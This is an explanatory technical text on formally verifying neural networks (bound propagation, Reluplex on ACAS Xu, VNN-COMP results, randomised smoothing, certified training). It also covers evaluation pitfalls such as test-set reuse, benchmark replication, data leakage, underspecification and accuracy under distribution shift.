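A proof shows that the output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated region, so it also covers harmful changes that an attack's search can miss. For example, the region might contain every version of a picture in which each colour value has changed by at most 8/255, and the limit might be that "pedestrian" keeps the highest score.

Testing cannot check every input in such a region. Even if each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture could only rise by a fixed amount, fall by the same amount or stay the same, the number of possible pictures would have 1,466 digits. Verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, therefore calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once.

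### Bounds worked by hand

Most of the networks that researchers have verified use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The simplest method, interval propagation, computes the lowest and highest values at each step.

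1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The same limits hold for x₁ + x₂.
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The output is at least 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and at most 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

These limits are valid but twice as wide as they need to be. The third step combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which can't occur together. For h₁ to be 0.8, x₁ must be 0.9 and x₂ must be 0.1, and then h₂ is 1.0.

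Linear bound propagation avoids this by writing each quantity in terms of the inputs. Here h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, so the output is −2x₂, which gives the true range of −0.2 to 0.2. If the safety requirement were an output below 0.3, linear bounds would prove it. Intervals would be too coarse to prove it, so their failure would not show that the network was unsafe.

Linear bounds are not always exact. Suppose x₁ instead lies between 0 and 0.2. Both sums now range from −0.1 to 0.3, so either ReLU may receive a negative number. The verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which are valid for any z in that range:

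0.75z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.075

Using the upper line for h₁ and the lower one for h₂ gives

h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂) = 0.075 − 1.5x₂ ≤ 0.225

The true maximum is 0.2, and interval bounds would give 0.3. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and 0.75 is the best choice here. For large networks, some verifiers find good slopes with gradient steps, much as training finds weights.

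### Splitting into cases

If the requirement is an output of at most 0.21, a bound of 0.225 does not prove it. Branch and bound divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. When x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the output cannot be above zero. When x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂. Since h₂ is never less than x₁ + x₂, the output is at most −2x₂, which is at most 0.2. Both bounds are below 0.21, so the network meets the requirement.

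A verifier keeps splitting ReLUs or dividing the input region until it has proved the property in every case or found an input that breaks it. This is difficult because the number of cases can double with every ReLU that the bounds leave undecided.

Constraint solvers approach the same problem by searching for a counterexample. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote the network, the input region and the opposite of the desired property as one set of constraints. If no input satisfies all of them, the property holds. All the constraints except the ReLUs are linear, and the standard simplex method handles linear constraints efficiently. But each ReLU's input can be positive or negative, so 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

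Reluplex avoids trying most of these combinations. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input implies, then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it runs, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine which case applied to each of the others. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every network.

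### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers had explored replacing it with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

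Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were independent and produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below two in a million, but only for encounters like the simulated ones. Each of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked covers every input in a stated region.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time for settled cases |
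|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Other aircraft directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each property | All proved | 11 hours |
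| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in four particular regions | 1 for each property | All proved | 89 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Only one of the two refuted properties indicated a fault in a network. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. It confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, which the researchers said retraining would address. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, so the 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, and the property itself needed correcting.

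Proofs have since become much faster. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1. In a 2026 competition, the verifier PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds to prove each of the first 45 ACAS Xu cases, which apparently test the same property on all 45 networks. Better hardware accounts for some of this difference. Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the time limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and refuting 47.

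### What current verifiers can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 cases. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 cases, or 94%. The table gives its results on seven of the benchmarks.

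| Benchmark | Weights in each network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences sent to chatbots) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
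| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for a network with 138 million weights, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. But it could not settle 77 cases for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. Transformers use more complicated functions than the ReLU, and these are harder to enclose between straight lines. No verifier proved any of the traffic-sign cases.

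These figures are not success rates for ordinary pictures, because the organisers of the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed pictures that a simple method could already verify. They had also removed most transformer cases in which an attack succeeded. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but that benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples, so it cannot be used to detect false proofs. ACT also received penalties for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect transformer score needs independent confirmation.

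### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's weights. Cohen and colleagues set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method turns the network into a new classifier that answers by majority vote.

1. Make noisy copies of the picture by adding random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value.
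2. Run the network on the copies and take the most common answer.
3. Run it on a fresh, larger batch of noisy copies and use the votes to calculate a lower limit p on the probability of that answer.
4. If p is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius R.

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. The formula holds because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how many votes can switch.

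Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and 9,900 of 10,000 copies are classified as "pedestrian". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that classification is at least 98.6%. Φ⁻¹(0.986) is about 2.20, so the radius R is 0.25 × 2.20 = 0.55. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this radius allows every colour value to change by about 1% of its range, or one value to change by 55%. The usual test limit of 8/255 for every value is about three times that 1%. Even if all 10,000 copies had been classified as "pedestrian", the radius would have been only 0.80.

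More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of the test pictures, a measure called certified accuracy. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, that radius allows each value to change by only 0.13% of its range.

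The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in the example). Certification also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 copies per frame, certifying every frame from a camera at 30 frames a second would take 300,000 network runs a second.

Randomized smoothing can also be used with noise other than Gaussian and data other than images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee and applies it to attacks that change labels in the training data.

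### Training networks that are easier to verify

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst change an attack finds, but the resulting network may still be hard to verify. Certified training also lowers the loss on the worst scores that the bounds allow. One common form is a weighted average:

loss = (1 − a) × loss under attack + a × loss at the bounds

Suppose the interval for the "pedestrian" score is 2.0 to 3.0, and the interval for the "no pedestrian" score is 0.5 to 2.4. For a picture of a pedestrian, the worst combination is 2.0 for "pedestrian" and 2.4 for "no pedestrian", which has a logarithmic loss of 0.91. An attack finds scores of 2.3 and 1.6, with a loss of 0.40. With a = 0.5, the training loss is the average of the two, 0.66. Training can lower it by narrowing the intervals or by improving the scores. Once the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest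 for "no pedestrian", the intervals are enough to prove that the answer cannot change.

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with a recent method of this kind and tried to verify each one on 10,000 test pictures. The table below shows four of the results reported by Ladner and colleagues. Its last column gives the share of pictures that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds.

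| Pictures and largest change to any colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The loss in accuracy is large. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy is 57.2%, compared with 93.7% for the leading model on RobustBench, although that model's extra training images probably explain part of the difference. Its robust accuracy of 73.7% was measured against particular attacks, so it is not directly comparable with the proved 35.5%.

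Slow verification can also hide an improvement. The wider network has lower certified accuracy at 2/255, but if every unsettled case were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. Nobody can tell which network is more robust until verifiers can settle those cases.

### Regions larger than a single picture

Most proofs about image networks cover a small region around one image. A certified accuracy of 66% is therefore a summary of thousands of separate proofs on a test set, and it has the same limits as any other test-set statistic.

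The regions can be very small. The MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns a robot's camera indoors, includes movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than those a real robot's camera makes. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 cases. Larger regions take longer to verify. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

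They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network on slightly different inputs, but this worked only on small networks. The comparison doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region of inputs.

Some proofs do cover all the conditions in which a system operates. In the cersyve benchmark, the networks are safety certificates for control systems, meant to identify states from which the system can stay safe. The verifier must check each certificate for every state within fixed limits. Three verifiers settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. These networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights.

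To verify a network that processes images, researchers can put a generative network in front of it. They then vary a few generator inputs that control a realistic change, rather than letting each pixel change independently. One benchmark slants handwritten digits in this way, and six verifiers settled all 72 cases. Another generates road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance and checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The winning verifier settled 20 of that benchmark's 21 cases. Such proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so engineers still need to compare those images with real ones.

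### Writing the property down

A verifier needs the property in mathematical form. Writing the property this way is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a formula that defines the set of all pictures containing a pedestrian. Proofs about pictures usually start from a picture that a person has labelled and assume that small changes to it leave the label correct.

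The safeNLP benchmark extends this approach to language. It uses sentences in which users ask a chatbot whether it is human, or ask for medical advice. Each sentence has variants with the same meaning, including misspellings and paraphrases, and a language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence, and a small classifier must give every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN refuted this property for 662 of 1,080 boxes, even though the classifier had been adversarially trained on such regions.

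It is unclear how many of these failures would affect users, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. A proof may not cover a new paraphrase, which could fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

The competition introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, a language for stating properties of networks. The new version can describe relations between several networks or several runs of one network, so engineers can use it to state monotonicity, the requirement that an output never falls when a certain input rises. Four verifiers found a counterexample in every case of a new set of 50 monotonicity cases for ACAS Xu networks.

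Proving that a network gives correct advice does not prove that two aircraft will avoid each other, because that also depends on how they move. Some researchers include the motion in the proof. In one benchmark, a second small network approximates a drone's movement, and the verifier checks whether the controller keeps the drone stable. Two verifiers reached a definite answer in all 80 cases, but the results apply to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

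### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, which can change the network's classification of an input near a decision boundary.

Rounding errors can also affect the verifier. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain valid on ordinary processors because its calculations there allow for rounding.

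Earlier competition rules allowed small violations of the constraints, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the allowed input region, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the region, and they ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the verifier still received points, but its answer could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle the exact answer.

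Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Two benchmarks test for these, one using logic puzzles with known answers and the other using counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. Across the regular benchmarks, the verifier NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and gave none. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce a record of each proof that a separate program could check, so engineers would not have to trust the verifier itself.

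### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of existing methods. According to Nemko, a certification company, it recommends combining three kinds of method. Statistical methods use mathematical models and probabilistic tests, for example to estimate robust accuracy from a sample of attacked pictures. Formal methods, such as Reluplex, prove properties. Empirical methods, such as a trial of a pedestrian detector on a test track, rely on experiments, simulation and expert judgement. Randomised smoothing combines a formal guarantee with a statistical estimate of the votes.

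ISO (2023) covers formal methods in Part 2, including how to select, apply and manage them. Part 3, the newest part, does the same for statistical methods. A draft dated December 2025 went out for comment, and in June 2026 the French version of ISO's catalogue listed the final draft as registered for formal approval, the stage before publication.

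## Re-testing benchmark models on new data

For years, researchers have chosen between image classifiers by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. This reuse could have inflated the published accuracies. Researchers can check this by collecting new images with the original procedure and running the unchanged models on them.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr, as the original team had done, and used only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Online workers then picked out the pictures that matched each class. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took new pictures from the same archive as the originals, and two of them did the labelling that students had done the first time. The new ImageNet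 test set had 10,000 pictures, and the new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000.

Every model they tested was less accurate on the new pictures.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
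| ImageNet, best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on the new data, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and none of the 15 models in the paper's main comparison moved by more than three places.

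The increase in error can come from three places. If S is the old test set, D the source it came from, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts, then

e(S′) − e(S) = [e(D) − e(S)] + [e(D′) − e(D)] + [e(S′) − e(D′)]

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the amount by which repeated use of the old test set has made the error measured on it too low. The second is the effect of any difference between the old and new data sources. The third is random variation from sampling the new pictures. For 10,000 pictures, this variation is about one percentage point at most, so it cannot explain the ImageNet drops.

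To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores most, and they should have lost most on new pictures. They lost less. The results lay close to two straight lines:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

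Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set therefore corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, as they had suspected in an earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They acknowledged a gap in the argument, because the lines would have looked the same if reuse of the old test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

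The scores were also sensitive to the choice of photographs. The researchers built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. When workers had picked the photographs 73% of the time on average, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%.

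### The dispute over how they selected the pictures

The test set whose pictures workers selected 73% of the time was meant to match the original ImageNet pictures, which workers selected 71% of the time. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the two sets did not match, because about ten workers had judged each picture, which made the measured frequencies noisy.

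An invented example shows how this noise makes a new test set harder. Suppose pictures are either clear, with a true selection frequency of 90%, or doubtful, with one of 60%. The original benchmark has already been filtered, so 80% of its pictures are clear, compared with 20% of the new candidates. If eight out of ten workers selected a picture from each group, the benchmark picture is probably a clear one whose measured frequency happened to fall below its true frequency, while the candidate is probably a doubtful one that happened to measure above its own. Their expected true frequencies are 86% and 69%, although both were measured at 80%.

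Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, while the new ones, which were meant to match, had 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained. They found the same bias in the first team's data, where using five workers' judgements instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

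The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. The corrected slope for ImageNet was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so later models' gains were no longer clearly larger on the new pictures than on the original ones. There was still no sign of the shrinking gains that heavy adaptive overfitting would cause. The remaining 3.6-point drop in accuracy could come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the pictures, or further selection bias.

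### Reusing a test set on Kaggle

The machine-learning competition site Kaggle offers a cleaner test of whether reusing a test set causes overfitting, because its old and new data usually come from the same source. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and their scores on the private part only at the end. If the division is random, a public score well above the private one suggests adaptive overfitting.

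Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. They looked most closely at 34 that were scored on accuracy, the busiest of which had about 35,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 percentage points, and positive and negative differences were roughly balanced. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, the differences were at most about 1 point.

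The other five competitions had larger differences but also obvious defects. One did not divide its data randomly, and the rest had very small test sets. One of these test sets contained about 4,000 brain recordings but was effectively small because the recordings came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

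Competitors can still exploit the public score if they try. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also concludes that competitors can easily overfit public leaderboards, citing the competitions with the largest differences between public and private results. The survey of 120 competitions is better evidence than these examples of how often such overfitting happens.

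Small test sets become unreliable fastest with repeated use. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. Even if competitors had chosen all 10,000 entries before seeing any scores, the union bound would give a margin of error of 25 points. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed one protection in *The Ladder*, which is to give competitors a new score only when it is clearly higher than their previous best.

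Kaggle competitors saw only a total score. A product team that examines each missed pedestrian and adjusts the detector to catch it learns far more about its test set, so the team can overfit to it much faster. The low rates of overfitting on Kaggle are therefore not evidence that such a team has avoided overfitting.

### Data leakage

A test set that nobody has reused can still give a false result if information from it has reached the model. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage. Its definition is broader than most because it includes test sets that do not represent the cases a claim is about.

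| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team reports accuracy on its training pictures |
| Processing all the data together | Developers fill in missing blood results with an average that includes the test patients |
| Choosing features on all the data | Developers keep the measurements that best predict sepsis in training and test patients combined |
| Duplicates | One photograph appears in both sets under two file names |
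| A feature that gives away the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Training on the future | Developers train a forecasting model on records from 2025 and test it on 2023 |
| Related examples in both sets | Frames of one video, or scans of one patient, fall on both sides of the split |
| An unrepresentative test set | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases |

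A random split can fail badly on video. If developers randomly assign 80% of the frames to training, about 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a detector can score well on the test by memorising the training frames.

Choosing features using all the data is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that are unrelated to sepsis, and 20 test patients, half of whom developed it. By chance, about 20 of the measurements will agree with the diagnosis for at least 15 of the 20 patients. If the test patients influence the choice of features, some of these measurements will tend to be selected and raise the test score without helping to predict sepsis in new patients.

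Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. A later version of the list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 studies in 30 fields as of May 2024. These counts include only known cases, so they do not show what proportion of all studies has the problem. Leakage can also go unnoticed for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions an oncology paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that collected over 600 citations before anyone found the error.

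Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage affects a conclusion. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on held-out data and published all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in all four and in none of the other eight. Some filled in missing values using training and test data together, and one used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

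Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three of the papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case of war higher than a randomly chosen case of peace. Leakage had affected the simple models too, but the complex ones were better able to exploit it. An unexpectedly large advantage for a complex model is therefore a good reason to look for leakage.

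Another of the 12 papers had a separate problem, a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. It reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than its competitors.

Most leakage is preventable if developers take a few precautions:

1. Decide what will count as a new case in use, such as a new patient or a new journey, and split the data by that unit before any other processing.
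2. Use only the training set to calculate averages, choose features and make extra copies of rare examples.
3. Search for duplicates and near-duplicates across the sets.
4. For every feature, record when its value will be available in use.
5. If the model makes forecasts, test it only on dates after the training data.

Shuffling the labels, as described earlier, can reveal some errors in the processing, but not a feature that gives away the answer, because the shuffle also breaks the connection between that feature and the label. Someone who knows the subject has to notice that a blood-pressure drug should not be among the features.

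Kapoor and Narayanan turned these precautions into a 21-question form, in which researchers must argue that their training and test data are separate, that every feature is legitimate and that the test set represents the cases they make claims about. The form would have exposed all the leaks in the four civil-war papers, although the people who checked this already knew what the leaks were. A reviewer cannot tell whether the answers are true without the code and data.

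### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a clean, representative test set may not show how a model will behave under other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently when conditions change.

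Their experiment is simple to repeat. They trained several copies of a model with the same data, design and settings, changing something that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. They confirmed that the copies scored about the same on held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. The researchers describe three kinds:

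- A stratified test compares groups within the ordinary test set, such as patients of different ages.
- A shifted test uses data that differ in a known way, such as pictures from another camera.
- A contrastive test changes one thing about an input, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

D'Amour and colleagues applied this to image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In all four areas, copies with similar held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests.

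Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the data. In one case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious marks. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so training any copy to maximise accuracy there favoured using it. With underspecification, one copy may use the misleading clue and another may not, and the held-out score does not favour either.

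Suppose engineers train five pedestrian detectors from different seeds, and each has a test error of 2%. In cloudy weather, their errors are 4%, 5%, 5%, 12% and 35%. If the engineers keep the last detector, their validation report will look as good as if they had kept the first. The average error in cloudy weather, about 12%, is close to the error of only the fourth detector.

The copy that goes into the product therefore needs its own stress tests, and so does every retrained replacement, even if the data and code have not changed. Training extra copies shows how much the results vary by chance, but a few copies may not be enough. If one copy in five has a serious fault, none of three copies will have it about half the time, and engineers would need to train 14 copies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers who use stress-test results to choose between copies need new tests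 for the final measurement.

Stress tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to specify. D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down what the model must do in each application and testing for it directly. They are also optimistic, because requiring the right behaviour need not reduce held-out accuracy.

### Predicting accuracy under shift

Testing a model in new conditions requires labelled data from those conditions, which can be expensive. The straight lines in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications suggest a cheaper method. Developers who have already measured several models in both the old and new conditions can fit a line to the results, then use it to predict the next model's performance in the new conditions from its performance in the old ones.

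Miller, Taori and colleagues used more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) to test how widely such lines occur. Some of their data came from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of real distribution shifts that includes wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and satellite pictures from later years. In the table, an R² of 1 means that the models lie exactly on a line, and 0 means that a line explains none of the variation.

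| Old and new data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a replication of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and the 2019 replication | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same pictures with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 and 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

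Miller and colleagues fitted these lines on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. In the CIFAR-10 replication, subtracting 0.45 from each model's original score on this scale reproduces all seven results in the paper's main comparison to within half a percentage point. The best model's original accuracy of 98.4% is 2.14 on the probit scale, and 2.14 − 0.45 = 1.69, which converts back to 95.5%. The weakest model's 85.6% becomes 73.0%, against a measured 73.1%. All the models lost about the same amount on this scale, although the stronger ones lost fewer percentage points.

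Recht and colleagues had proposed a simple model that would produce such a pattern. Suppose each network has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

If the pictures become harder on average but their difficulty varies as much as before, every network's score drops by the same amount. The researchers offered this as an illustration rather than the true explanation, and it fails if a change in conditions affects some networks much more than others.

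Accuracy on the original data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data in Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples in which the new samples come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged each design over ten training runs, so differences between random seeds don't fully explain it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new data, although adding fog did not, so finding that relationship under one condition doesn't guarantee it under another.

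Models that are more accurate on old data can even be less accurate on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels and irrelevant features can together cause this. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on something irrelevant to the right answer. This may do little harm on data from the same source but cause many errors where the irrelevant features take other values. The researchers proved the result for linear models under stated conditions and also observed it in experiments.

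Old and new scores can also fall along a line when some of the models aren't doing the task. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) examined models trained on tables of data that a language model had converted into lists of numbers. Some of the models gave nearly every input the same answer, which could create a false correlation between old and new scores. Developers should check for such models before they use the line to predict new scores.

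Developers can measure how often pairs of models agree without any labels from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies on the original and new data follow a line, agreement between networks tends to follow nearly the same line. Developers can then use the agreement line to predict accuracy from unlabelled pictures, but this is risky if the models share a fault. For example, five detectors that all rely on shadows could agree almost perfectly under cloud while missing the same people.

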